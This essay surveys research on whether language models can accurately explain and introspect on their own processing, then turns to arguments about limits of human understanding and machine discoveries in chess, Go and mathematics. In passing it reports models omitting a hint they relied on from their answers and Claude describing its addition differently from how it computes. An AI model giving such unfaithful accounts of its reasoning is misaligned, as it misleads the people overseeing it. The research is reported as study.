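Other models also use methods that nobody learns at school. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three mid-sized models that represent numbers along a helix, a shape like a coiled spring. They propose that the models add numbers much as one adds hours on a clock face. On a clock with ten hours, each hour is 36 degrees, so a number a sits at the angle

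θ(a) = 36° × a, less any full turns

The number 36 is at 216° and 59 is at 324°. These add up to 540°, or 180° after subtracting a full turn, which is the position of 5.

A circle with ten positions, like a clock with ten hours, gives only the last digit of a sum, so a model needs other circles to find the whole total. Goodfire's *a geometric calculator* describes a model that uses several circles of different sizes. For 6 + 8, it finds that the total leaves a remainder of 0 when divided by 2, and a remainder of 4 when divided by 5 or 10. Larger circles can then distinguish 14 from 4 or 24. Claude 3.5 Haiku may not add in this way, but these studies make it less surprising that a network's method differs from the one it describes.

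The model probably learned this explanation from human writing, which often describes how to carry a 1. It would presumably give the same explanation for how a schoolchild got 95. Nisbett and Wilson proposed something similar about people.

The causes may differ, though. A transformer can draw on its internal activity from earlier tokens while it writes its explanation, so some information about the addition may still be available. But training did little to reward an accurate description, because the people who wrote the training text and rated the answers didn't know how the network adds.

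The question "How did you get that?" is also ambiguous, because the person asking may want the cause of an answer or a reason to believe it. The school method is a good reply to someone who wants a reason, as a teacher questioning a pupil often does. It is misleading only if someone takes it as a description of how the network got the answer.

### Models that predict themselves

Models may still have some information about themselves despite these failures. Binder and colleagues (2024) trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, such as which of two options it would choose. They then trained a second model to predict the first model's behaviour from records of that behaviour. The first model predicted itself better than the second model did, which suggests that it used information the records didn't contain.

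Song and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, point out that two models may differ in ways unrelated to self-knowledge. Someone's identical twin might predict their choices better than a stranger who had studied them for years, even though the twin has no access to their thoughts. A model resembles itself even more closely than twins resemble each other. Song and colleagues also note that the models needed special training before they showed strong signs of introspection.

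*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which researchers asked models whether sentences were grammatical and compared these judgements with the probabilities the models assigned to the sentences. A model's judgements matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of other models.

Plunkett and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing whether a model can explain a decision. They trained models to give randomly chosen weights to different features when making a choice. A model choosing between flats, for instance, might have to give light twice as much weight as noise. The models could then report their weights fairly accurately. Because the weights were random, general beliefs about flats would not have helped.

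This is good evidence that a model can have accurate information about its own preferences. But the model may have stored that information during training, as a person remembers being fussy about noise, and may not be observing how it makes each choice. Binder's result has a similar limitation, because a model can predict its answer to a question by starting to answer it, which requires no separate ability to observe itself.

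### Planted concepts

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, tested whether models can notice their own current activity. He recorded the pattern of activity that goes with a concept, such as writing in capital letters, and added it to the model's activity during an unrelated request. He then asked whether the model noticed anything unusual. In one case it reported an "overly intense, high-volume concept".

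Claude Opus 4.1, one of the best performers, noticed and named the planted concept in only about 20% of trials, but models very rarely claimed to notice something when nothing had been planted. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, by Macar, Yang and colleagues, also reports moderate detection rates and no false alarms, whereas a model that was guessing would have raised many. Detection worked best in models that had been through the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

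In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the test on large public models. The models could often detect that something was wrong but not identify what it was, and they guessed common, concrete words such as "apple". Like people who confabulate, they filled a gap in their information with a plausible answer.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that the models detect a change to their internal activity. Planting a concept also makes the situation unusual, and a model could be responding to that instead. To test this, they added trials in which they left the network unchanged but described the model in the prompt as obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters) and Qwen 3 (32 billion) often reported these trials as planted thoughts. When the models could also choose "the text was manipulated",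 they still failed to tell the two kinds of trial apart.

This weakens the claim that the models recognise tampering, but they may still be able to observe themselves. A person may notice that their heart is racing without knowing whether coffee or nerves caused it. Singh and colleagues accept that a system could monitor its states without knowing where they came from. They couldn't run the test on the Claude models Lindsey tested, because outsiders can't alter those models' internal activity.

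Singh and colleagues made a stronger case against another kind of test, in which models predict labels that researchers derived from the models' own internal activity. A simple program that saw only the input text did as well as the models. When the team broke the link between the labels and the meaning of the text, the models' accuracy fell almost to chance. Success on the original test therefore required no self-knowledge.

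Developers may be able to improve this ability through training. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model learned to name planted concepts, including some that were not in its training. Low scores in untrained models are therefore a poor guide to what later models could do. But Singh and colleagues warn that training may only add a mechanism for passing this particular test.

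### The part of a network that can reach speech

People seem able to report only a small part of what their brains do. Global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s, offers an explanation. The brain has many specialised processes that run without awareness. A few pieces of information at a time enter a shared workspace, where processes for speech, planning and reasoning can all use them. According to the theory, we are conscious of whatever is in the workspace.

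Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, report something similar in Claude. They looked for representations that the model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does so. For each layer ℓ of the network, they measured how a small change in the activity h at one token affects the final layer's activity there and at later tokens, and averaged this over a thousand texts:

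J_ℓ = average of (∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ)

Gurnee and colleagues used J to convert a layer's activity into a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. A high score for "spider" means that, across many contexts, this activity tends to make the model mention spiders at some point. Averaging over contexts matters because activity may lead to a word in one text for reasons specific to that text. They call the set of activity patterns they found this way the J-space.

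The researchers had selected these patterns only for their connection to words, so it was unsurprising that the model could report them. More interestingly, the model also reasons with them. Given the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answered 8, and "spider" appeared in the J-space although the word was in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed to 6. Across 50 questions with a similar hidden step, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

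Activity outside the J-space had much less effect on what the model reported. The researchers asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and split its representation of each item into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part accounted for only about 6 or 7% of the variation in activity. Swapping the inside part for another item's put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, while swapping the outside part did so in 5%.

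Some tasks don't depend on the J-space. The researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then identified the passage as French and gave "Bonjour" as the word for hello. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. The network evidently contained the correct information and used it to write, while its report was based on the altered representation.

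In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two neuroscientists who helped develop the modern version of global workspace theory, compare the model's false account of how it does addition to choice blindness in people. In both cases, the system acts in one way and describes itself as acting in another. They add that researchers have not yet documented this mismatch between action and description well enough in the J-space.

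When Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 appeared in turn in the J-space. This suggests that Claude, like people doing mental arithmetic, may be able to report the result of each step but not the process that produced it. The evidence about Claude comes from two different versions, so researchers would still need to trace both the steps and the reports in a single version.

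People can't report most of their own processing, and the proposed cause is that speech can use only what enters a small shared store. Gurnee and colleagues have found signs of the same cause in a machine, which is the kind of evidence needed to conclude that a human limit also applies to machines. This cause wouldn't explain every failure, since the models that acknowledged a hint in their reasoning and then left it out of their answers clearly had the information.

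The J-space only partly resembles the human workspace. The human workspace holds three or four items, while the J-space has about 25 patterns active at once. Many of these overlap, and Dehaene and Naccache report that they amount to about six coherent ideas. Activity in the brain's workspace sustains itself through loops, whereas a transformer passes activity through its layers once for each token. Information enters the brain's workspace either suddenly and completely or not at all. The J-space behaves somewhat like this when the model reads an ambiguous word, but the match isn't fully established.

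Gurnee and colleagues call their method imperfect. It finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, so it may miss others that Claude can report. Most of the evidence comes from the company that makes Claude, though *J-Space*, an independent explanation of the work, reproduces a small example on a public model. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude has experiences.

### Opening up the network

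The main difference between studying a model's explanations and a person's is that researchers can record all of the model's activity, change any part of it and rerun it exactly. Dehaene and Naccache say that swapping the contents of awareness "remains a dream for neuroscientists". Johansson and Hall couldn't directly change which face a person was thinking of, so they swapped the photographs by sleight of hand.

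Access to a model's internals helps researchers settle questions that are almost impossible to answer about people. Psychologists still argue about whether shoppers were right to deny that position influenced their choice of stockings. With a model, researchers can look for a representation of position, remove it and see whether the choice changes. They can also repeat the same choice thousands of times without fatigue, suspicion or memory of the last answer affecting the results.

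A complete recording of a model's activity is still far from an explanation. It consists of billions of numbers, and the J-space accounts for less than 10% of the variation among them. Researchers have to guess what the rest represents and test each guess. Anthropic can alter the activity of its own models, but most people who rely on Claude can see only the text it writes, so they are in much the same position as someone listening to a stranger explain a decision.

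### Whether machines should have to explain more

Philosophers disagree about how much explanation people should demand from machines. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) worry in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that machines are held to an unrealistically high standard because people overestimate how transparent human decisions are. We ask a judge for her reasons, meaning what she believed and what she was trying to achieve, rather than a description of her neurons. Zerilli and colleagues argue that machine decisions should be justified in the same way, and that some proposed rules would demand more explanation than is useful.

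In *Algorithmic and Human Decision Making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh (2022) defend a double standard, arguing that some situations require more transparency from an algorithm than from a person. They apply this argument to automated transport.

The evidence about people supports the first part of Zerilli and colleagues' argument. Human explanations are often incomplete and sometimes false, so a machine's failure to explain itself perfectly isn't enough to disqualify it. A high standard can also lead to less fair decisions. If a model assesses loan applications more fairly than the bank's staff, waiting until someone can explain its inner workings means the staff keep making the decisions.

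An explanation in terms of reasons may be less useful when it comes from a machine. A driver who says she braked for a pedestrian shares our concept of a pedestrian, so we have a fair idea of when she will brake again. A self-driving car's image classifier may rely on patterns that people can't see, in which case the same explanation would give us little idea of when the car will brake again. A single model may also make millions of decisions, so a hidden prejudice in a lending model would affect everyone who applies, rather than only the applicants who meet one prejudiced loan officer.

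There is less excuse for relying on a machine's own account than on a person's, because a machine's decisions are often easier to test. A bank can resubmit 10,000 old applications with only the postcode changed and count how many decisions change. It does not need to understand the network's inner workings or trust the model's account of itself. The test is harder to run on a loan officer, who would soon notice that he was seeing the same applications twice. But it can only reveal the influence of details that someone thinks to change, so finding an unsuspected influence may still require looking inside the network.

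## Arguments that human understanding has a fixed limit

Looking inside a network helps only if people can understand what they find. Defenders of cognitive closure argue that humans can never understand certain truths, however long they study or however well someone explains them. The philosopher Owen Flanagan nicknamed these defenders the "new mysterians", after the rock group Question Mark and the Mysterians.

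### Problems and mysteries

The linguist Noam Chomsky divides unanswered questions into problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, and mysteries, which they aren't. He believes people have a science-forming faculty, the mental abilities they use to invent and judge theories. Like any product of biology, it has a definite structure, and the structure that makes it good at some subjects may make it bad at others. Chomsky considers it a truism that such a faculty has limits.

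One question that Chomsky thinks may be beyond human understanding is why people act as they do. In *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding* (2014), he credits Descartes with noticing that people constantly use language in new ways that suit their circumstances but aren't caused by them. Someone who hears rain may mention the washing, complain about the forecast or say nothing. All three make sense, and it is hard to imagine a theory that would predict which one the person will do.

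There is evidence that particular human faculties have built-in limits. The MIT Press Reader's *Noam Chomsky and Andrea Moro on the Limits of Our Comprehension* mentions Moro's experiments on languages that are "impossible" for the brain. In one experiment, published in 2003, German speakers learned invented rules, such as always putting the word for "no" after the third word of a sentence. A brain area involved in grammar did not respond to these rules as it did to the rules of real languages. The participants learned them anyway, so a limit on one faculty need not limit the whole mind.

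The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued more generally that every finite mind has some structure, which lets it think some thoughts and not others. He called the idea of an unbounded mind incoherent. Fodor (1983) uses the term "epistemic boundedness" for the idea that the mind's structure restricts which problems people can solve, and therefore what they can know. If he is right, machines must have such limits too, though not necessarily the same ones as people.

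Fodor discusses thoughts that a mind can't express because it lacks the concepts. *Epistemic boundedness* (1993) adds other possible sources of limits, including how a mind can combine its concepts, which hypotheses it can come up with, and the physical system it runs on. It also compares the limits of individuals with those of societies, which matters because people can borrow concepts they could never have formed alone. Someone who knows only that a quark is whatever physicists mean by the word can still ask how many there are in a proton. Borrowing works only if someone, or perhaps some machine, already has the concept.

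### McGinn's argument about consciousness

The philosopher Colin McGinn has given the most detailed argument that one particular question is beyond us. In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), he asks how a physical brain can produce conscious experiences, such as seeing yellow. He calls a type of mind "cognitively closed" with respect to a property if its ways of forming concepts can't lead it to grasp that property. The property can still be real, just as radio waves were real before anyone could detect them.

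1. Some natural property of the brain, P, explains how the brain produces consciousness.
2. People can look for P only by examining their own experience or by studying the brain.
3. Examining experience doesn't reveal how it depends on the brain.
4. Studying the brain reveals only physical things in space and whatever is needed to explain them, which doesn't include P.
5. So people can't grasp P.

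McGinn supports the fourth step with an account of where scientific concepts come from. For example, people arrived at the concept of a molecule by imagining much smaller versions of objects they could see. He thinks that applying the same method to what we see in the brain would only give us more physical parts. He doesn't conclude that consciousness is supernatural. He thinks P may be quite simple, and that a mind that formed its concepts differently might find it easily.

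The second step is hard to reconcile with McGinn's later acceptance that people don't seem to get their mathematical concepts from perception or from examining their own experience. He suggests that a mind that formed all its concepts without relying on either might solve the problem. But people already have this ability and use it constantly in physics. They can also combine evidence from perception and from experience by recording volunteers' brain activity while asking them what they experience. This research may never find P, but McGinn needs to show that it can't.

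### Rats and prime numbers

The argument for cognitive closure that people find most persuasive is probably the comparison with other animals. A rat can learn many mazes, but not one in which it has to turn at every prime-numbered junction. McGinn points out that a monkey may be able to understand things a rat can't, and that we may be able to understand things a monkey can't. It would be surprising if humans, unlike these other species, could understand everything.

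1. Every other animal has a mind that can't grasp some truths.
2. The human mind evolved in the same way as theirs.
3. So the human mind can't grasp some truths either.

The psychologist Steven Pinker adds that natural selection is economical. Our ancestors didn't need to understand the universe to have children, so brains that could understand it would have been wasteful.

This argument infers a limit in people from a limit in rats. Like an inference from people to machines, it needs both to share the cause of the limit. Rats may fail because they have no words or symbols for numbers, a cause people don't share. If they fail because any finite brain must have some limits, people do share the cause, but this is Fodor's general argument and the rat example adds nothing to it. Vlerick (2014), in *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure*, also denies that closure follows from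 the biological constraints on human thinking.

Pinker's argument is a good reason not to assume that people can understand everything, but the same reasoning would have ruled out much of what they now know. *The end of science?* (Boudry, Vlerick and Edis, 2020) imagines extraterrestrial anthropologists visiting Earth 40,000 years ago. The visitors see that human brains evolved to deal with slow, medium-sized objects in weak gravity, and conclude that people will never understand curved space-time or quantum mechanics. Human biology has changed little since then, yet physicists have accurate theories of both.

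Evolution is not much better evidence that human understanding has no fixed limit. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher argued that a world in which intelligent creatures evolve must be intelligible. Our ancestors did have to understand their surroundings to survive, but only at the scale at which they lived.

### Apes and superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom extended the comparison with animals to AI in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He described three ways a system could be far more intelligent than people. It could think like a person but much faster, combine many minds, or think better. He called the third "quality superintelligence" and said it would be at least as far above human intelligence as ours is above that of chimpanzees, dolphins or elephants.

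Bostrom has good reason to separate the quality of thinking from its speed. Giving a chimpanzee a thousand times as long to think probably wouldn't help it learn calculus. A larger brain isn't enough either, since an elephant's is larger than a person's. If a machine were as far beyond us in quality of thinking as we are beyond chimpanzees, it might know things that we couldn't learn even if it tried to teach us.

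The large gap between chimpanzees and people doesn't show that a similar gap could exist between people and a more capable mind. It may come mostly from a single change, such as gaining the ability to combine symbols in endless new ways, and a mind can gain that ability only once.

A machine much more intelligent than we are might still fail to solve McGinn's problem of how the brain produces consciousness. In *Too hard for our kind of mind*, a review in the London Review of Books, Fodor says that either we aren't smart enough for the problem or we are smart in the wrong way, and that these may be the same thing. The difference matters for AI because McGinn says that our descendants could have much larger frontal lobes and still fail, as long as they based their concepts on perception and introspection. A machine could therefore surpass people at everything they do and never solve the problem,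 while a less capable machine whose concepts differed more from ours solved it.

McGinn calls a problem relatively closed if some kinds of mind could solve it and others couldn't, and absolutely closed if no possible mind could. He leaves open which applies to consciousness, but says he would not be surprised if the problem turned out to be absolutely closed, in which case superintelligence wouldn't help.

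### Following every step

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch rejects the comparison with apes. He defends universality, the claim that a mind able to follow any step-by-step procedure can in principle understand anything another mind can.

Boudry and colleagues suggest that human thought can be extended indefinitely, as a universal computer's abilities can, while other animals may be like adding machines. The comparison comes from the theory of computing. In 1936 Turing described a simple machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape, modelled on a person calculating with pencil and paper. He proved that one such machine, called universal, can do the work of any other if given a description of it. An adding machine can't do this, and extra time would never enable it to play chess.

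1. A universal computer could carry out the steps by which any mind thinks.
2. A person with enough time and paper can carry out any steps that a universal computer can.
3. So a person can carry out the steps by which any other mind thinks.
4. So a person can in principle understand whatever any other mind can.

On this view, minds that can follow any procedure differ only in speed and memory, and people can make up for a lack of either with patience, paper and computers.

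The first premise depends on Deutsch's principle that a computer could simulate any finite physical system, which Landgrebe and Smith dispute. The last step is more doubtful, because the man in Searle's Chinese room follows every instruction and learns no Chinese. The systems reply, that the whole room understands Chinese, doesn't help Deutsch, because he needs the person to understand too. Someone who spent thousands of years calculating one token of a language model's answer would know which token came out but probably not why.

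Deutsch answers that people do more than follow instructions. They invent, criticise and improve explanations, and he sees no reason why any good explanation should be out of reach of this process. He may be right, but Turing's theorem doesn't prove this claim about human creativity, because it implies only that a person could simulate an alien physicist on paper.

Aaronson (2011) suggests in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that to know Spanish or the rules of bridge is to have a method for answering a huge range of questions in a reasonable time. By this standard of understanding, a student who can check each line of a proof but can't say what would happen if one assumption changed has followed the steps without understanding the proof.

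Aaronson also considers a table that lists a reply to every possible conversation. It would pass any test of conversation, but it wouldn't fit inside the observable universe. Some critics of Searle argue that a program that passed such tests and was small enough to exist would need abstract concepts and an ability to reason, since nothing else could explain its small size. Aaronson finds this argument extremely interesting but is reluctant to say whether such a program would be conscious.

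### Counting the steps

Universality concerns what people could understand with unlimited time. Aaronson, a computer scientist, argues that philosophers are wrong to treat the time a calculation takes as a mere practical detail. If the number of steps grows exponentially, the difference in quantity becomes so large that it is effectively a difference in kind. His example is the difference between reading one 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book.

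One way to search for a proof is to try everything. There are 2ⁿ strings of n binary digits, and a program can check whether any of them encodes a valid proof. A person who never slept might check one string a second, while a computer might check a billion.

| Length of proof (n) | Strings to check | Time for the person | Time for the computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 17 minutes | a millionth of a second |
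| 20 | 1.05 million | 12 days | a thousandth of a second |
| 30 | 1.07 billion | 34 years | 1 second |
| 32 | 4.3 billion | 136 years | 4 seconds |
| 62 | 4.6 × 10¹⁸ | 146 billion years | 146 years |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 4 × 10²² years | 40 trillion years |

The person's search takes longer than a lifetime at 32 binary digits, only enough to store four letters of ordinary computer text. The computer is a billion times faster, but its search takes equally long at 62 digits, just 30 more, because each extra digit doubles the work. Aaronson notes that the universe would decay into black holes and radiation long before any computer finished searching for a proof of 1,000 digits.

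People and fast machines therefore face nearly the same limit when the work grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Speed makes far more difference when the work grows slowly. If a problem of size n takes n² steps, a person who completes one step a second could solve problems up to a size of about 50,000 in 80 years, while the computer could reach about 1.6 billion. A person could in principle solve a problem between these sizes, but only the computer would finish it in that time.

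A practical limit of this sort matters as much as a limit in principle to anyone who needs an answer this century, but a better method might remove it. Mathematicians don't find proofs by trying every string, and Gödel pointed out in a 1956 letter that nobody had ruled out a fast general method for finding them. Whether one exists depends on whether P equals NP, which is an open question. Roughly, P contains the tractable problems, which a computer can solve fairly quickly, and NP contains those whose solutions it can *check* fairly quickly.

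Checking an answer is often easier than finding it. In an example Aaronson takes from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, many people could confirm that 43 × 37 = 1,591, since the product equals 40² − 3². Far fewer could find the factors from 1,591 alone. Almost all specialists assume that P and NP are different. If so, people may be able to check some answers they would never have found in the time available.

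A good concept can also make a long search unnecessary. Suppose 1,001 pigeons must go into 1,000 holes, with no more than one in each. A person sees at once that this is impossible because there are too few holes, but the puzzle-solving programs Aaronson describes try one arrangement after another and would need an exponential number of steps to establish it.

This makes universality less reassuring. Two minds might be able to carry out the same steps in principle, yet one that lacks a concept could need longer than the age of the universe to do what the other does in a second. But the pigeonhole argument takes only one sentence to explain. So if a superintelligent machine's advantage came from better concepts, it might be able to teach them to us, even if we would never have found them ourselves.

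### Understanding the question

The philosopher Daniel Dennett objects that people, unlike apes, can at least understand the questions they can't answer. A monkey, for example, can't ask what an electron is. Boudry and colleagues quote his warning that framing a supposedly unanswerable question sets in motion "the very process that might well prove you wrong".

McGinn's paper already contained the reply that a mind can understand a question without being able to answer it. He imagines a mind that can form ideas only by copying what it has perceived, as David Hume thought human minds did. It might notice that the pressure of a gas rises with its temperature and wonder why, but it could never find the answer, because it couldn't form the idea of molecules too small to see.

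Dennett's objection still weakens the comparison with animals, because we can ask about consciousness, while a monkey can't ask about electrons. The comparison would fit truths that we can't even ask about, but nobody can give an example of one.

A question may also have no answer because it rests on a mistake. In *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, Vlerick and Boudry (2017) give the example of explaining how an eternal soul enters and leaves a mortal body. If there are no such souls, no one can find the explanation, however intelligent they are. Vlerick and Boudry suggest that our intuitive description of consciousness may be similarly flawed.

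### True theories that nobody finds intuitive

"Beyond human understanding" can mean that people can't arrive at a true theory of something, or that they can't grasp the theory intuitively once they have it. Vlerick and Boudry call the first representational closure and the second psychological closure.

| | The theory people have makes intuitive sense | It doesn't, or people have no theory |
|---|---|---|
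| People can reach the true theory | The shape of an ordinary cube | Quantum mechanics, perhaps |
| People can't reach the true theory | A convincing false theory | What McGinn claims about consciousness |

Mathematicians have an accurate theory of the tesseract, the four-dimensional version of a cube, but probably can't picture one. A cube in n dimensions has

2ⁿ⁻ᵏ × n! / (k!(n − k)!)

parts with k dimensions, where n! means 1 × 2 × … × n and 0! is 1. With n = 3, this gives the 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces of an ordinary cube. With n = 4, it gives 16 corners, 32 edges and 24 faces. Anyone who can do the arithmetic can get these answers without seeing the shape in their mind.

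Vlerick and Boudry accuse McGinn of arguing for representational closure with evidence of psychological closure, such as how confused people feel when they think about mind and brain. The charge is only partly fair, because McGinn's 1989 paper also argues that none of our ways of forming concepts leads to P, the property of the brain that explains consciousness. If he is right, we could not reach the theory at all. But one step of that argument depends on bewilderment. He invites readers to imagine a visible property of the brain that would remove the mystery, and predicts that they will fail. Their failure would not show that the limit is permanent, since nobody in 1800 could have imagined quantum mechanics either.

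People can do a great deal with a theory they don't find intuitive. Satellite navigation depends on the theory of curved space-time, and physicists make extremely accurate predictions with quantum mechanics, although Richard Feynman said that nobody understands it.

Vlerick's *How Our Biology Constrains Our Science* (2017) raises the further possibility that some ways of representing the world are closed to us, although no part of the world is. Alien scientists with very different minds might describe things we understand using theories we couldn't read. Physicists, for example, usually represent a quantum state as a vector, but they can also use a Wigner function, which resembles a set of probabilities except that some can be negative. Both give the same predictions, so a physicist who never learned one of them would still have access to all the facts.

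### How tools move the limit

Boudry and colleagues distinguish bare brains from scaffolded brains, which have the help of tools and other people. Film and sensors turn ultraviolet light into pictures people can see. Tools for thinking likewise turn a task the brain can't do into tasks it can. Writing keeps intermediate results on paper, so they don't take up working memory. Mathematical notation lets people reason correctly about a tesseract without picturing it. Climate scientists leave most of their calculations to computers.

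Division of labour moves the limit further. Probably no physicist understands every detail of the discovery of the Higgs boson. Each understands one part and relies on colleagues for the rest. Boudry and colleagues say that the scientific community as a whole understands the discovery. The community can answer new questions about it, find mistakes in it and design the next experiment, which is most of what people want from understanding. Some may still doubt that a group can understand what none of its members does, as Searle doubted that a room could understand Chinese.

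Comparisons can make a strange theory more intuitive. Students first learn that an atom is like a solar system, and later learn where the comparison fails. The solar system was itself once hard to understand, and the idea that the Earth moves went against common sense. Newton explained orbits by imagining a cannonball fired from a mountaintop, so one comparison can build on another. With practice, experts in quantum mechanics can often tell that an answer is wrong before they can say why.

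Mathematics has given people concepts, such as curved space-time, that no other experience would have suggested, so defenders of closure seem wrong if they reply that tools only help people use the concepts they already have. The better objection is that progress may come to require too much effort. The physicist Max Planck thought that each advance in science makes the next one harder and requires more division of labour. Boudry and colleagues therefore expect that if human knowledge does reach a limit, progress will slow gradually rather than stop suddenly, as each advance takes more effort.

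They also say that mysterians must show that no possible combination of tools, including tools not yet invented, would bring us closer to an answer. Nobody could meet this standard, so the mysterians' failure to meet it is weak evidence against them. Past successes also can't prove that every truth is within our reach.

### What would count as evidence

A long record of failure to answer a question is weak evidence that people can never answer it. McGinn himself calls it suggestive but not conclusive. In the seventeenth century John Locke thought that the true science of matter would always be beyond us, and McGinn accepts that Locke now seems to have been wrong.

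The clearest evidence against a claim that humans can't solve a particular problem would be a solution. If researchers found a theory that explained how brain activity produces experience and correctly predicted what people would experience in new situations, McGinn's claim would be false, even if everyone found the theory bewildering. The more general claim that some truths are beyond us could still be true, because it isn't about any particular truth.

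AI could provide better evidence for closure than philosophers have had. Suppose a machine produced a theory that was short enough to read and whose predictions kept turning out right, but people couldn't learn to use it. The theory has to be short because failing to learn one too long to read would show only that people lack time. Researchers would then need to rule out bad teaching. They could give people years of study, computers and several versions of the theory, then test whether those people could predict new cases correctly. They could also give the same lessons to machines of different designs.

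If the machines learned the theory while people never did better than chance, cognitive closure would be a good explanation. The result would also count against Deutsch's view that people can understand anything another mind can. If people improved slowly, the result would fit what Boudry and colleagues describe as a swamp. If people learned to predict correctly but still found the theory baffling, the closure would be only psychological.

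A machine's failure to answer a question would mean less if people had also failed to answer it. The question might be one that no mind could answer, or it might rest on a mistake. Language models also learn largely from human writing, so they could lack the same concepts as the people who wrote it.

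## Machine discoveries in chess and mathematics that people had to learn

Computers have already found things that no person knew, including new strategies in board games and proofs of famous theorems. These cases are a rougher test of human understanding than years of lessons followed by an exam, because people often had to work out for themselves what the machine had found. But the discoveries are real, and some turned out to be much easier to learn than they first seemed.

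### A proof nobody could survey

According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two countries with a shared border have the same colour. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879 that was short enough for any mathematician to read. Percy Heawood found a mistake in it eleven years later.

Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken finally proved the theorem in 1976 with the help of a computer. Suppose that some maps need five colours, and take one with as few countries as possible. We can assume that three countries meet at every corner. If nₖ is the number of countries with k neighbours, a formula of Euler's implies that

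Σ (6 − k) nₖ = 12

If every country had six or more neighbours, the left side couldn't be positive, so at least one country has five or fewer. Suppose it has three. If we shrink it to nothing, four colours are enough for the smaller map that remains. When we put the country back, it can take a colour none of its three neighbours has, so the map didn't need five colours after all.

Kempe had a cleverer argument for four neighbours, but his argument for five was wrong. Appel and Haken replaced that case with more than 1,800 arrangements of several countries. They showed, largely by hand, that every smallest map needing five colours must contain one of these arrangements. They then used over 1,000 hours of computer time to show that no such map could contain any of them.

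The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that accepting this result changes what mathematicians mean by a proof. He thought a proof should be surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can go through all of it, but nobody could go through the computer's part. He concluded that people know the theorem partly by experiment, much as they know facts of physics. He imagined Martian mathematicians who trust a genius called Simon so completely that they write "Simon says" in place of a difficult step. We have good evidence that computers calculate reliably, but that evidence is about computers rather than the maps in the theorem.

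Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveyability affects how people check a proof, not whether it is a proof. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker added that mathematicians had always relied on long calculations, and that trusting a person to calculate correctly also depends on experience. Kempe's proof supports these replies, since experts could survey all of it but missed its mistake. A computer proof can therefore show people that a theorem is true, and sometimes give them better grounds for believing it than a readable proof would.

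A machine's proof may leave mathematicians ignorant of why the theorem is true. The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person doesn't then know everything about the process that matters to justifying its result. The process is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible for them to know all of this. Essential opacity resembles cognitive closure, but it concerns a process, so a person may fully understand a theorem whose proof is opaque to them.

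Four mathematicians cut the number of arrangements to 633 in the 1990s, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier had a computer check the whole proof, including the parts people had done by hand. But for decades nobody found an accepted proof that avoided the long search. Mathematicians understood the strategy and could examine any single arrangement, but they could not examine all of them together.

### What players learned from chess and Go programs

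Chess allows a more direct test of learning, because a player who understands a machine's idea should find better moves in new positions. Lisa Schut and colleagues reported such a test using AlphaZero in *PNAS* in 2025.

They began by recording the network's activity as AlphaZero considered possible continuations of a game. For each position they compared z⁺, the activity along a continuation it preferred, with z⁻, the activity along one it rejected. They then looked for a list of weights v that satisfied

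v · z⁺ > v · z⁻

across many positions. The dot means multiplying each number in one list by the matching number in the other and adding the results. If v is (1, 0, −1), then activity of (3, 5, 1) scores 2 and activity of (2, 6, 4) scores −2. A list of weights that consistently separates good continuations from bad ones may represent a concept that AlphaZero uses.

Schut and colleagues kept only concepts that seemed new and teachable. They counted a concept as new if AlphaZero's games expressed it better than human games did. To test whether it was teachable, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated the concept. Most concepts failed this test, which required the weaker version, once trained, to find the stronger version's moves in new positions more often than a copy trained on unrelated positions did.

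Four leading grandmasters then solved puzzles based on the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves for those puzzles, and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. All four scored higher on the new puzzles, though some improved much more than others. The moves and continuations they studied came without explanations in words, so the players had to find the common idea themselves.

This evidence is encouraging but weak. If each player's score had been equally likely to rise or fall, all four would still have risen one time in 16. The experiment had no comparison group that studied other hard puzzles, so practice may also explain part of the improvement. The test for teachability had already removed the concepts that a weaker network couldn't learn, which are the ones people are most likely to fail to learn too. The experiment suggests that experts can learn some of AlphaZero's knowledge,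 but it doesn't show how much.

Shin and colleagues, including Griffiths, had far more data for their 2023 study of Go, also in *PNAS*. They examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. A strong Go program estimated the player's chance of winning after each move and compared it with the chance after the move the program rated best. If the player's move gave a 49% chance and the program's move would have given 52%, the player lost three percentage points.

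By this measure, professionals began to make clearly better decisions after AlphaGo and similar programs beat them. They also played more moves that nobody had tried before in the same situation, and these new moves were more often good. Players therefore seem to have done more than play their old repertoire with fewer mistakes.

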